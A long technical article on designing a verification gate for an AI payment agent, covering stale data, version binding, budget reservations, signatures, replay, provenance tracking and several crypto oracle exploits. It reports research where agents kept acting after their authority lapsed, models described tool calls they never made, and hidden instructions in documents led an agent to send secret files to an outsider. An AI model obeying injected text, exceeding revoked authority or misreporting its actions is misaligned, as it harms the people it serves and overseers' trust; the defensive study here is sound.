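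A broken feed can look the same as a working feed in a calm market until the next heartbeat is due. Shortening the heartbeat reduces that period but costs more in fees. Chainlink's *Lower Heartbeat and Deviation Thresholds on Select Arbitrum Data Feeds* (April 2026) announced shorter heartbeats and lower deviation thresholds for nine feeds on Arbitrum, a blockchain network. Chainlink also publishes a separate signal of whether a network's sequencer, the component that orders transactions, is running. Chainlink says this helps prevent mass liquidations by allowing a grace period in which customers can react.

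The payment freeze needs a heartbeat too. The settings service could send "no freeze" with the current time every 30 seconds, and the gate could treat the status as missing after 90 seconds without a message. The service would have to read the setting again for each message, because a signal that the message queue generates by itself proves only that the queue is working.

A deviation threshold would suit the budget. If the ledger reports only changes of 50 dollars or more, the gate can subtract 50 dollars from its copy of the remaining budget before comparing it with an invoice. Transit time still has to be handled separately, because reports of several large payments may be on their way to the gate at once.

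### Reading the source at the moment of use

The gate can also query the source for every request. This removes the polling interval, but every action then waits for the source, and the gate has no current value when the source is down.

*Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google avoids most of this overhead. The system decides who may open what in services such as Drive, Photos and YouTube. It keeps copies of its permission lists in more than 30 locations, and an outdated copy can cause the "new enemy" problem. For example, if Alice removes Bob from a document and then asks Charlie to add new text, a server that still uses the old list can let Bob read that text. Consulting the latest list for every check would prevent this, but it would require slow worldwide synchronisation and make the system less available.

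Zanzibar instead uses consistency tokens. When Charlie saves the new text, Zanzibar checks the latest list and issues a token that encodes the time. The application stores the token with the text and sends it whenever somebody tries to open the document. Zanzibar must then use a list at least as recent as the token. A nearby copy of the list is usually recent enough, since most documents have not changed in the last few seconds. Pang and colleagues found that checks with tokens more than ten seconds old were about a hundred times as frequent as checks with newer ones. The median response time for the checks with older tokens peaked at about 3 milliseconds.

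A payment gate could use such a token to keep related facts in order. If a manager approves an invoice after a clerk has corrected the supplier's account number, the approval could carry a token that requires the gate to use a copy of the register containing the correction. But the token sets only a minimum for how recent the copy must be, so the gate could still miss that the manager withdrew the approval an hour later. Zanzibar relies on tokens when someone wants to read a document, but checks every modification against the latest list. A payment is a modification, so its gate should also check the latest state.

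### The gap between the check and the action

A fact that is current when the gate approves an action can change before the action happens. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Agents widen it because a model may spend seconds reasoning, or days waiting for a person's approval, between reading a value and acting on it.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, introduced TOCTOU-Bench to study these gaps. It contains 66 tasks in banking, travel, office work and the chat program Slack. By examining the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, they judged that 56 tasks involve reading something and later acting as if it had not changed. They tested three defences, mainly with the model GPT-4o:

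- Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage such plans reduced their number from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls detected 25 percent of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, and 14 percent of those the agent planned.
- Fusing two tool calls into one removed the model's thinking time between them. In the combined test, the gap shrank from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

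With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 percent, a difference of about three runs on 66 tasks. The fused call gives an attacker much less time, but the data can still change within 0.08 seconds unless the system that holds it prevents the change.

Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and found only one other dedicated study of the problem. That study, *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), examines agents that operate a web browser. A button may move after the agent has located it, or a price may rise above the user's budget after the agent has checked it. Rashidi sees the same weakness in lingering permissions and installed plugins, where software checks an authorisation once and then relies on it indefinitely.

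### Expiry times and version numbers

An expiry time limits how long a permission can outlive the facts behind it. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token may stay valid after its task is done, or expire before then. People who are asked to reauthorise too often may also grant broad approvals just to stop the requests.

How long an agent may rely on a fact, such as a permission, should depend on how fast the agent acts. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) argues that the possible damage after a permission is revoked grows with the agent's speed times the permission's lifetime, and proposes limiting the number of times a permission can be used instead of how long it lasts. A one-hour permission could allow the payment agent to make 60 payments after a manager withdraws it, or 600 if the agent becomes ten times faster. A ten-use permission allows at most ten payments at either speed.

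A version number can show whether the underlying facts have changed, which neither limit does. Every change to a record raises its version number, and the permission includes the number the approver saw. The system refuses the action if the current number differs.

*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) defines "consumer-time validity" as the requirement that a permission or stored value still be valid when a component relies on it, and demonstrates a failure that this requirement prevents. In the experiment, while one session of a coding agent waited for approval to overwrite a file, a second session obtained its own approval and saved a newer version. When the first session's approval came through, the software checked the user, the file, the operation and the version of the permission rules, but not the version of the file, so it overwrote the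 newer work. Nobody had revoked the approval, so a revocation check would not have helped.

This was the only live run that met the conditions for the failure, so it shows that the failure can happen but not that it is common. Zhang, Jing and colleagues then built 300 cases. Without version binding, the software overwrote newer work in all 160 cases with a conflict. With binding, it blocked all 160 overwrites and carried out all 140 valid actions. An expiry time could not match this, because a window short enough to exclude a quick edit would also cut off a careful reviewer.

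The same technique works for an agent's authority as a whole. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading order that is authorised under version 41 of the agent's limits and then waits in a queue. New evidence then leads the system to tighten those limits, creating version 42, and the gateway rejects the old order.

### What version checks block and what they miss

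A version check treats every change to a record as important, so it can block safe actions. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran 16 kinds of infrastructure operation, such as restarting a job or granting a role, on a PostgreSQL database while another program changed related data. When the change was harmless, such as an updated audit field, the version check still blocked 80 percent of the actions. A check of the actual conditions, such as whether a data snapshot had passed validation, blocked none. Across all the scripted trials, 74 percent finished safely with the condition check, compared with 38 percent with the version check.

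The 80 percent depends on how many of the harmless changes touched the record, so another system would have a different figure. The condition check let through all five additional hazards that its list of conditions did not cover, so its reliability depends on how complete that list is.

A builder can easily spoil either check by taking the version number from the model instead of from the software that read the record, because the model may copy it wrongly. In the experiment, Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had seen in 44 percent of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the changed record. Checks that relied on the models' numbers allowed unsafe writes in 4.9 percent of decisions, while checks that used the numbers recorded by the software allowed none.

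The check and the write also have to be atomic, meaning that no other change can come between them. Zheng and colleagues tested software that checked first and wrote in a separate step. They forced a change between the two steps and recorded unsafe writes in 45.5 percent of trials, the same rate as with no check at all. In the atomic version, the condition check took a median of only 0.19 milliseconds.

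Bhadane and colleagues propose a stricter rule. If any fact behind an approval changes, the agent loses permission to act, even if the fact later returns to its old value. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, their design identified 15 approvals that later events had invalidated, and stopped 14 of the actions in time. The comparison system never rechecked anything, so the replay does not show whether the design is better than a simpler check just before the action. For the payment agent, the right choice depends on the fact. A budget that dips and recovers is harmless, but someone should investigate if a supplier's bank account changes and then changes back.

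A version check can also be applied to the wrong record. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a software release just before the owner withdraws approval. The files have not changed, so a check of their version still passes. The paper also examines 17 security advisories for three agent products. In five, an approval stayed in force after the facts it depended on had changed, and in the other 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did.

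A gate that checks both the approval and the version can still fail if it checks them separately. Suppose Anna approves version 7 of an invoice, and the supplier then amends it to version 8. Ben approves version 8 but then withdraws his approval. The gate looks for a live approval and finds Anna's, then looks for any approval of the current version and finds Ben's. Both checks pass, but no live approval covers version 8. The gate must find a single approval that meets every condition.

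An agent cannot reliably replace these checks. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which the authority to act lapsed midway. Without notice of the change, all five usually completed the task anyway, even when they could have discovered it by querying the system. Timely notices prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but were less effective with Qwen and Gemma.

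### Reserving a shared budget

Version checks work badly for a budget because many legitimate payments draw on it at once. Each payment changes the record, so the others fail the check even when there is enough money for all of them.

Peng and Wu built a prototype called MasuGate for this problem, described in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026). In their simplest example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits when two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit. A gate that checks both requests against the same figure approves both, and the team spends 11. Software that checks only for conflicting account changes misses this, because the transfers come from different accounts and conflict only over the team's budget.

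MasuGate requires every rule and action to declare which shared facts it uses, such as one team's budget. It then locks those facts from the start of the check until the action finishes. The result must be the same as if the actions had happened one at a time, with a fresh check before each.

In a larger test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. An uncoordinated check let through 79.4 on average over five runs. The Cedar engine, which received the amount spent as part of each request, let through 80.8. MasuGate let through exactly 50, as did a single lock on the whole system and a hand-written database transaction.

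The single lock is simpler, but it makes unrelated payments wait for each other. With no added processing time, MasuGate handled 88.9 transfers a second, about 13 percent fewer than the single lock. When each transfer took 10 milliseconds, MasuGate handled 86.4 a second and the single lock 52.7.

Human approval makes the choice harder because the budget can change while a manager is deciding. Peng and Wu tested one transfer awaiting approval alongside 16 unrelated transfers and one that competed for the same budget.

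| Design | Unrelated transfers | Competing transfer | Transfer awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock everything until the manager decides | Wait | Waits | Goes through |
| Check the budget again after approval | Proceed | Takes the money | Fails despite the approval |
| Lock only this team's budget | Proceed | Waits, then fails | Goes through |
| Reserve the amount | Proceed | Fails at once | Goes through |

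Checking again is safe but wastes the manager's decision. In a test with more teams, it lost every pending approval, while reservations and locks on individual budgets lost none. However, both slowed the prototype under heavy load. With 64 teams, 12.4 percent of unrelated transfers finished during the one-second approval period with reservations, compared with 18.0 percent when MasuGate checked again. A reservation can also cause a needless refusal if the manager says no, so it should expire after a reasonable time.

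Protecting one shared fact does not protect the others. In a simulated procurement process, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit used a built-in counter to keep agents within their daily cost limits, but its decisions about team budgets and stock still became stale. On average, only 59.0 of the 71.6 purchases it completed were valid, compared with all 70.6 of MasuGate's.

These workloads were scripts without a language model, so they show how the gates handle competing requests but not how often real agents make them. The guarantee fails if anyone changes the budget outside MasuGate, for example with an administrator's script.

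The larger difficulty for the payment agent is that a bank will not take part in the company's database transaction. Peng and Wu outline a solution but leave its design and testing to future work. The gate would reserve the money and then send the payment with a unique identifier, so a retry cannot pay twice. Once the bank's answer is clear, the gate would deduct the reserved amount or release it. If the answer is unclear, the money would stay reserved until somebody finds out what happened.

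### Limits for the payment agent

The imaginary company might settle on the following arrangement. The time limits are examples based on one payment a minute and the costs in its inventory.

| Fact | Method | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining budget | Reserve the amount in the ledger before paying | No separate age limit, because the ledger checks and reserves in one step |
| Supplier's bank account | Bind the approval to the version of the register entry | Any age, provided the version is unchanged |
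| Approval of the invoice | Read it at the moment of use and allow it to be used once | A few seconds |
| Sanctions status | Poll the list, and check waiting payments again when it changes | As short as the screening service permits |
| Payment freeze | Push changes, with a heartbeat every 30 seconds | 90 seconds |

A newer value can be riskier than an older one. A supplier's account number that changed this morning deserves more suspicion than one that has been stable for years, so the company may want to wait before using it. Some oracles similarly delay new prices deliberately.

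The freeze and the sanctions status also need a second check when a payment leaves the queue for the bank. Without that check, a payment the gate approved at 17:00 could go out with the next morning's batch even if finance had declared a freeze overnight.

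## Verifying who supplied a fact

A forged value can still meet its age limit. An intruder who can write to the message queue between the approval system and the gate could insert an approval dated one second ago. The gate therefore has to verify where a fact came from before using it.

If the gate reads the source directly over an encrypted connection, the connection identifies the source. But many feeds pass through copies and queues, and a secure connection protects only one step. A digital signature stays with the message through every step. The source creates the signature with a private key that nobody else should have, and the gate checks it with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the message.

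The gate also needs a list of which facts each key can authenticate. It might accept a purchasing manager's key for approving invoices but not for lifting a payment freeze. The company has to remove the key from the list when the manager leaves.

### What the signature has to cover

A signature protects only the details in the signed message. Suppose a manager, Anna, approves invoice 1041 for 700 dollars, and the approval system signs the message "Approved by Anna, 10:00". An intruder attaches that message to invoice 1042, which is for 7,000 dollars. The approval is genuine and the signature is valid, so a gate that checks nothing else will pay the 7,000 dollars. Each detail added to the signed message prevents one kind of misuse:

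| What the signature covers | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|
| Approver and time | Use the approval for any invoice |
| Also the invoice number | Raise the amount or change the account |
| Also the amount | Send the 700 dollars to another account |
| Also the account | Submit the same approval again and collect twice |
| Also a unique number that the gate accepts only once | None of these |

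The gate has to compare these details with the payment it is about to release. If it compares them with a copy of the invoice that arrived with the approval, the two will match even when the payment goes somewhere else.

The signed details also need clear boundaries between them. If the software joins the invoice number to the amount, invoice 12 for 3,400 dollars and invoice 123 for 400 dollars both become "123400", and a signature for one is also valid for the other. Errico's specification for signed records of agent actions therefore requires the signature to cover a canonical serialization, a single fixed way of writing out each record.

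Programmers sometimes leave important details out of the data that gets signed. OpenZeppelin's *The Notorious Bug Digest 9* describes signatures that did not cover the choice of authorisation rule, so someone could swap the rule after the signers had finished. Zellic's *Signing Blind* describes a contract that prepared Bitcoin transactions for signing, but the signed data omitted the amount, and any caller could supply a false one. OpenZeppelin's *The Notorious Bug Digest 7* describes signatures that covered each timestamp but not the address of the validator that reported it, which let an attacker manipulate the time the blockchain calculated.

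Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf, ties an approval to one transaction. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), the merchant first signs the final checkout. The user's purchase authorisation and separate payment authorisation both contain a digest of that checkout, so neither is valid for a different one. If the user is absent, the agent signs both with its own key, and the merchant and the payment provider check them against limits that the user signed earlier.

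Even a complete signature is reliable only if the approver's screen showed what was being signed. If Anna's screen shows 700 dollars while the software submits 7,000 for signature, she authorises the wrong payment. Aviv and colleagues therefore list accurate display as one of AP2's security requirements and assume that no language model runs the approval screen.

### Old messages with valid signatures

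A signature remains valid when someone resends the message. Suppose the settings service signs a "no freeze" message every 30 seconds. An intruder records the one from 9:59, waits until finance declares a freeze at 10:00, then blocks the new messages and keeps resending the old one. If the signed text doesn't include the time, payments will continue indefinitely. If it does, the 90-second age limit stops them at 10:00:30.

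A gate that queries the source itself can prevent this replay altogether by sending a fresh random number with each query. The source includes that number in its signed answer, so an answer recorded earlier contains the wrong number.

An approval may legitimately be hours old, so it needs a different defence. The gate records each approval's unique number when it accepts the payment and rejects any later use of that number. This step must be atomic, like the budget check, and the gate must keep the number at least until the approval expires.

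In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on AP2 payment authorisations. A baseline that checked only the signature and expiry time stopped none of the replayed or redirected payments, while their verifier stopped all of them. The verifier recomputed a digest of the task, agent, merchant and permitted scope from the incoming request, compared it with the signed digest, and accepted each authorisation only once. It needed both the digest comparison and the single-use rule because they stopped different attacks. The checks took about 3.8 milliseconds on average at 10,000 transactions a second.

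The scores of zero and 100 percent result from the test's design, because the attacks targeted exactly the checks that the baseline lacked. They do not measure how common such attacks are. However, some of the scenarios can occur without theft. A badly configured scheduler can submit a valid authorisation several times while retrying, and a debugging log can expose one to anybody who reads it. Version 0.2 of AP2, which Google released in April 2026, added defences against replay.

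### Bonzo Lend and the missing check

These checks protect a gate only if the code that performs them is correct. Bonzo Lend, a lending service on the Hedera blockchain network, lost about $9.05 million on July 11, 2026, because its oracle accepted a price update that nobody had signed.

According to The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026), the attacker deposited 250 SAUCE tokens, worth a few dollars, as collateral. The attacker then sent the oracle, run by the company Supra, a price about a trillion times too high. The update's signature was all zeros, but Supra's verifier accepted it as valid. Within seconds, the attacker borrowed 6.63 million USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, and 34.5 million wrapped HBAR, a form of Hedera's own currency. A legitimate update restored the price 45 minutes later, and Bonzo paused lending five minutes after that.

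The verifier tested whether the signature matched a public key without first checking that both were real. BlockSec's *~$36M Lost* (2026) explains that the comparison was mathematically correct but did not show that an authorised signer had approved anything. Supra has since added three checks on the inputs. In an account quoted in Rekt's *Bonzo Finance*, Supra concludes that rejecting empty keys and signatures would have been enough to prevent the attack.

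The lending contract worked as programmed. BlockSec notes that the contract read the latest stored price and calculated how much the borrower could take, without checking the oracle's signatures itself. The forged price therefore led to a false allow.

Supra's chief executive said the flaw had been publicly visible for two years. Rekt found several audits of Bonzo's own contracts but none of the verifier that failed. Bonzo's bug bounty also excluded other companies' contracts. A gate's inventory should therefore name the code that verifies each fact and the person responsible for testing that code, even when a supplier wrote it. QuillAudits' *Bonzo Finance $9.05M Oracle Verifier Zero-Signature Exploit (Explained)* (2026) adds that Bonzo had no second price source for SAUCE.

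Other oracles have failed to check the sender, or have checked it badly. Move Maverick's *Price manipulation* attributes an October 2025 attack on Typus Finance to one missing check, which let any address update the oracle's prices. Stake DAO's *Votemarket Incident Disclosure* (2026) reports that a flaw in the organisation's reward system went undetected for about 17 months.

### Ostium and the genuine signature

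Four days after the Bonzo attack, the trading platform Ostium lost $23.75 million, although its verifier worked as designed. Ostium's contracts accept price reports signed by addresses on an authorised list. The attacker submitted false bitcoin prices with valid signatures, then repeatedly opened and closed positions to collect artificial profits. QuillAudits' *Ostium $23.75M Price Report Signer Compromise Exploit (Explained)* (2026) reports that the whole theft took about five minutes.

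In The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026), Ostium attributes the loss to unauthorised access to its systems outside the blockchain and reports no evidence of a flaw in its contracts. How the attacker got in is less clear. Galaxy Research's *Ostium Left an Opening for Exploiters and $24m Went Out the Door* describes an attacker who held an authorised signing key, but QuillAudits wrote on July 21 that Ostium had not disclosed whether the attacker used a leaked key, a breached server or something else.

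Keeping a signing key inside a device that never releases it stops an intruder from copying the key, but an intruder who controls the server connected to that device may still be able to request signatures. For example, if the payment agent's approval system signs on behalf of all managers, someone who breaks into it can approve any invoice. When each manager signs on a separate device instead, the intruder must also compromise one of those devices to create a valid approval.

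Galaxy Research also says the false price report carried a future date. A gate should reject future dates, allowing a few seconds for differences between clocks, because a message dated tomorrow would otherwise pass every age limit until then. At Ostium, this check might have blocked the false report, but an attacker able to sign anything could have used the current time instead.

Bonzo's verifier accepted a message with no valid signature, which a correct signature check would have stopped. Ostium's verifier correctly found that an authorised key had signed the false price, so catching it would have required another safeguard, such as a limit on price changes or a second signer.

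### Sources that do not sign their data

Most websites do not sign their pages. The payment agent's gate can open its own connection to the government's sanctions list and check the website's certificate, so it needs no further proof of origin. But the gate cannot log in to a supplier's bank account, and a screenshot of the account page is easy to fake.

A recording of a supplier's encrypted connection to a bank's website does not prove what the bank sent either. The website proves its identity at the start, but after that both sides protect their messages with secret keys that they share. A dishonest supplier could use those keys to fabricate a reply that looks as if the bank had sent it.

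Town Crier, which researchers at Cornell presented in 2016, solves this problem with attested hardware. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or change. The processor signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains a digest of the program. Town Crier uses a program running in such an area to fetch the web page, and the recipient checks the attestation to confirm that a genuine processor ran the expected code.

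DECO, a 2020 system, needs no special processor. It splits one of the visitor's secret keys between the visitor and a verifier, so neither can fabricate the website's reply alone. The visitor must commit to the received data before the verifier reveals its share. The visitor can then use a zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographically proves a statement without revealing the data behind it. For example, a supplier could prove that the bank's page shows a certain account number and company name without revealing the balance. Later tools, often sold as zkTLS, develop the same idea. Some instead place the verifier on the network path, where it records the encrypted traffic.

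| Method | What the gate can verify | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | The holder of a certain key signed this exact message | The people and systems that control the key |
| Proof from a web connection | A certain website sent these data | The website, and a verifier that does not collude with the visitor |
| Attested hardware | A genuine processor ran a certain program | The processor's maker and design, the program and the data it received |

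Someone with physical access to a machine can defeat its attestation hardware. The WireTap attack, published in 2025, used an inexpensive device placed between an Intel server processor and its memory to recover the key that signs attestations. An attacker with such a key can sign an attestation for a program that never ran in the protected area. Attestation is therefore weaker evidence when the person who gains from a false value has physical access to the machine.

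All these methods prove who supplied a fact, but not that the fact is true. If a clerk swapped two digits in a number, an attested program would copy the wrong number unchanged.

### Keeping facts out of text the agent can write

An agent's language model receives its instructions, the pages it reads and the results of its tools as text, and it can confuse one with another. If a supplier's invoice contains the sentence "Finance has already approved this payment", the agent may pass this on as a fact. Therefore, no fact should reach the gate through text that the agent, a web page or a tool can write.

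Signing an agent's final request does not verify who supplied the facts behind it. Aviv and colleagues point out that AP2's signatures protect a transaction only after signing and do not cover the product listings, tool results and messages from other agents that shaped it. An attacker who manipulates those inputs may get a valid signature on the wrong purchase. Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. No complete public deployment was available, so they built a test system and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

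#### Separate channels

The payment agent may specify which invoice to pay, but the gate should look up the approval, account and budget over its own connections, with credentials the agent does not have. The agent also must not be able to change those records. If the company gives it a tool for updating the supplier register, a fraudulent email could trick it into entering the thief's account number, just as it could trick the clerk, and the gate would then read that number over a secure connection.

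Some facts exist only in a conversation. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built a gate called FORGE and gave it airline rules that depend partly on the customer's stated reason for cancelling. The conversation can establish what the customer said, but a rule that depends on whether a flight was cancelled needs the airline's record.

#### Receipts from the executing system

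A gate sometimes has to verify past events, such as whether the agent has run a required sanctions check. The agent's own report is not enough, because models sometimes describe tool calls they never made. A receipt is a signed record of an action, and its reliability depends on who signs it.

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the runtime, which is the program that carries out the model's tool calls, signs a receipt containing the tool's name, the time, and digests of the input and output. The model never sees the signing key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for an invented call. But the same secret key is used to create and check receipts, so anyone who can check one can also forge one. Errico instead requires signatures that outsiders can verify with a public key, and asks for more detail, including the human the agent acted for, the rule applied and any approver.

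Relying on a runtime's receipt still means trusting the company that operates the runtime. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving the request sign the receipt instead, and contrasts this with existing designs in which the agent or its operator signs. For a supplier payment, the bank would sign. The company's gate may be able to rely on the company's own runtime, but a supplier or auditor who suspects the company would want the bank's signature.

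Receipts also create a privacy risk. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that its receipt logs can retain sensitive content and need access controls and limits on how long a company keeps them. Receipts are still unusual in research on agents. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do and found little reporting of records that reveal tampering or carry an attestation.

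#### Provenance tracking

Provenance tracking records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action. FORGE does this outside the agent by linking each new model output to every earlier message the model received. It marks anything that may depend on untrusted text. One of its rules blocks an email to a recipient outside the organisation if the email may depend on both untrusted text and sensitive data.

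Palumbo and colleagues first tested this with a document containing hidden instructions to send secret files to an outsider. An agent running GPT-4.1-mini with only a written warning against leaks sent the files in all five trials. With FORGE, the agent did not send them in any trial and still completed the harmless task every time.

They also used AgentDojo, a larger benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks. The comparison agent already had one defence, a prompt that repeated the user's request.

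| AgentDojo result | Repeated request only | With FORGE added |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 72.5% | 63.8% |

FORGE prevented most of the remaining attacks, but about a quarter of the ordinary tasks that had previously succeeded now failed. A stricter design that controls information flow offered similar security but completed only 33.2 percent of tasks when there was no attack.

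The guarantee holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and keeps a faithful record of events and influences. A missing link in that record can hide an attack, so unnecessary links are safer, but they can cause false refusals. They also accumulate, because each new message may depend on everything the model has read.

A rule against any influence from outside text would block every payment the agent proposes, because every invoice comes from outside. A narrower rule would trace where the destination account number came from. The agent could take the invoice number and amount from the supplier's document, subject to Anna's signed approval, but the gate would accept an account number only from the supplier register. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that supports a decision from text that merely influenced it. An invoice can therefore lead the agent to propose a payment without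 counting as evidence that the account belongs to the supplier.

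## Checking whether a correctly signed fact is true

A value from a verified source can still be false, so the gate also needs to test the value itself. The right test depends on how the value became false.

A correctly signed fact can be false because of an honest error at the source. Rekt's *The Loop Contagion* mentions that in May 2025 an oracle briefly misreported the price of deUSD, a token meant to be worth one dollar, as $1.03. People who had borrowed deUSD appeared to owe about 3 percent more, and the lending service Euler liquidated over $500,000 of their positions.

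The other cause is poisoning, in which someone changes the thing being measured. The source still measures and reports it correctly. An employee could poison the payment agent's budget by entering a $5,000 refund that will never arrive, waiting for the agent to make a payment, and then cancelling the entry. The ledger would actually contain the higher balance at the moment of payment.

Asking the source again may expose a temporary error, but a poisoned source gives the same false answer again. An attacker who poisons the source can also study the gate's checks and choose a value that passes them.

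### A true report of a manipulated market

On February 22, 2026, an attacker took more than $10 million from a lending pool on Blend, a service on the Stellar blockchain. The pool accepted collateral in USTRY, a token backed by US government bonds and worth about $1.05. According to Blockaid's *73% Quarantined*, the price oracle, Reflector, calculated USTRY's price by averaging trades on Stellar's own exchange over five minutes, giving larger trades more weight.

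Rekt's *Yieldblox* reports that less than a dollar's worth of USTRY traded there per hour before the attack. It describes how the attacker used one account to offer about 1.2 tokens at $107 each and another to buy 0.05 of a token at that price. This trade was worth about five dollars, but it was the only one in its period, so it set the average. The oracle reported roughly $107 at 00:15 and again at 00:20. Minutes later, the attacker borrowed a million dollars in USDC and 61 million XLM, Stellar's currency, against tokens actually worth about $160,000. Stellar's validators later froze 48 million of the XLM.

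The pool's developer said someone had manipulated the oracle, but Reflector, quoted in Protos' *YieldBlox lending pool hit by $10M hack on Stellar*, said it "quoted correct prices". BlockSec's *YieldBlox DAO Incident on Stellar* (2026) blames the pool's operator for relying on an easily manipulated market. An earlier $125,000 audit contest did not help because the oracle was outside its scope. Rekt notes that the contract's check for sufficient collateral worked as the auditors had verified, but used a price of $107.

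Reflector's number accurately reflected recent trades, but the lending rule depended on how much the pool could get by selling the collateral. The two amounts are close when many people trade, but nobody would have paid $107 each for 150,000 tokens. The inventory should therefore record both what a source measures and what the rule depends on. For the budget, the ledger shows what staff have entered, while the rule depends on how much the team can spend.

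### Fixed limits

The simplest defence is a fixed range of acceptable values. A range of $0.90 to $1.20 would have stopped the Blend attack with almost no extra work. But somebody has to choose the range in advance, and it becomes dangerous when the true value moves outside it.

The cryptocurrency Luna fell below its price feed's range in May 2022, when it dropped from a peak of almost $120 to fractions of a cent. Rekt's *Blizz Finance, Venus Protocol* explains that the feed, provided by Chainlink, had a built-in minimum of $0.10. Venus Protocol, a lending service that used the feed, reported that the feed stopped at $0.107 at about 09:20 UTC on May 12, while the market price kept falling to about one cent. Anyone could then buy Luna for about one cent and deposit it as collateral that Venus valued at almost eleven cents.

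The Venus team noticed the difference four hours later and paused the service at about 15:15. It initially put the shortfall at $14.2 million. Blizz Finance lost over $8.3 million in the same way and shut down. The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol* (2022) reports that Chainlink described the minimum as a circuit breaker against brief crashes and manipulation, and said it had reminded users to pause their applications.

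The lack of a minimum caused the opposite failure on October 10, 2025. Bloomberg's *Third-Largest Stablecoin Briefly Loses Dollar Peg in Crypto Rout* (2025) reported that USDe, a token Ethena designed to stay close to one dollar, fell to 65 cents on the exchange Binance during a market crash. Ethena was still exchanging USDe for other dollar tokens at close to full value.

LlamaRisk's *When Pricing Breaks* (2025) finds strong evidence that Binance valued this collateral largely by trades on its own exchange. Each forced sale therefore lowered the price that triggered the next one. Binance later paid about $283 million to users who had lost USDe and two other kinds of collateral, according to Protos' *How Binance’s USDe ‘depeg’ cost the exchange millions*. Binance also announced a minimum price for USDe, the same safeguard that had failed at Venus.

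Venus suffered damage because it kept lending at the last accepted price after the feed had stopped. Rejecting a value is much safer than replacing it. A gate should mark a fact as doubtful when it falls outside a limit, and should not use the limit or an old value as if it were the current one.

### Limits on the speed of change

A limit on how fast a value can change compares each value with a recent one, so nobody has to predict the right range years ahead. According to Blockaid, which sells monitoring services and helped trace the stolen money, the Blend pool had such a limit. Its software was supposed to reject any price change above 10 percent, but it compared each price only with the one just before it. At 00:15 the price had risen a hundredfold. By 00:20 both of the latest prices were $107, so the change was zero and the check passed.

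Rekt reports instead that the software passed on the latest price and no check of this kind was triggered. If Blockaid is right, the attacker only had to wait five minutes. A gate can prevent this by comparing each new value with the last one it accepted, not the last one it received.

A patient attacker can still move the value in small steps. A price that rises 10 percent every five minutes increases a hundredfold after 49 steps, or about four hours. This would cost very little in a market as empty as USTRY's, but it would be expensive in a busy market, where the attacker would have to keep buying from everybody who wanted to sell at the false price.

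The limit also delays true changes. If it permits a fall of 10 percent an hour and the market price suddenly halves, the recorded price takes seven hours to catch up, and the lender overvalues the collateral until then.

### How a safety limit caused liquidations at Aave

On March 10, 2026, a limit of this kind produced a false price at Aave, a large lending service. The asset was wstETH, a token that accumulates the rewards its holders earn for helping to run Ethereum. Its exchange rate against a related token, stETH, therefore rises slowly and predictably, and a sudden jump would suggest manipulation. Aave's protective software, called CAPO, calculates the highest plausible rate from a reference rate and the date of that reference:

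cap = reference rate × (1 + permitted yearly growth × years since the reference date)

If the reported rate is above the cap, Aave uses the cap instead. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026), written by the company that operated the updates, describes how the cap went wrong:

1. The stored reference rate was 1.1572. The company's software calculated that it should be 1.2282, the actual rate seven days earlier.
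2. The contract allowed the reference rate to rise by at most 3 percent every three days, so it rose only to 1.1919.
3. The contract placed no matching limit on the date, which moved to seven days earlier as planned.
4. Seven days of permitted growth from 1.1919 gave a cap of about 1.1939, although the true rate was about 1.228.

Aave therefore valued wstETH 2.85 percent too low. That was enough to affect borrowers in E-Mode, an Aave setting that permits larger loans when the prices of the collateral and the borrowed asset tend to move together. Aave liquidated 10,938 wstETH, worth about $26 million, from 34 accounts. The traders who carried out the liquidations gained about 499 ether. Lenders lost nothing. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) reports a plan to compensate the borrowers with 141.5 recovered ether and up to 345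 more from Aave's treasury.

In reply to questions about the incident, Chaos Labs explained that nobody had updated the reference rate for over a year. Several assets shared the 3 percent limit, which looked generous for wstETH because its rate changes by less than 0.1 percent a week. But after a year without updates, the reference needed a 6.1 percent correction. The old reference had presumably done no harm because its date was also old, which gave the cap a year of growth. The new reference of 1.1919 was still too low. At the growth rate implied by the company's figures, it would have needed a date about four months back, but the update gave it a more recent one.

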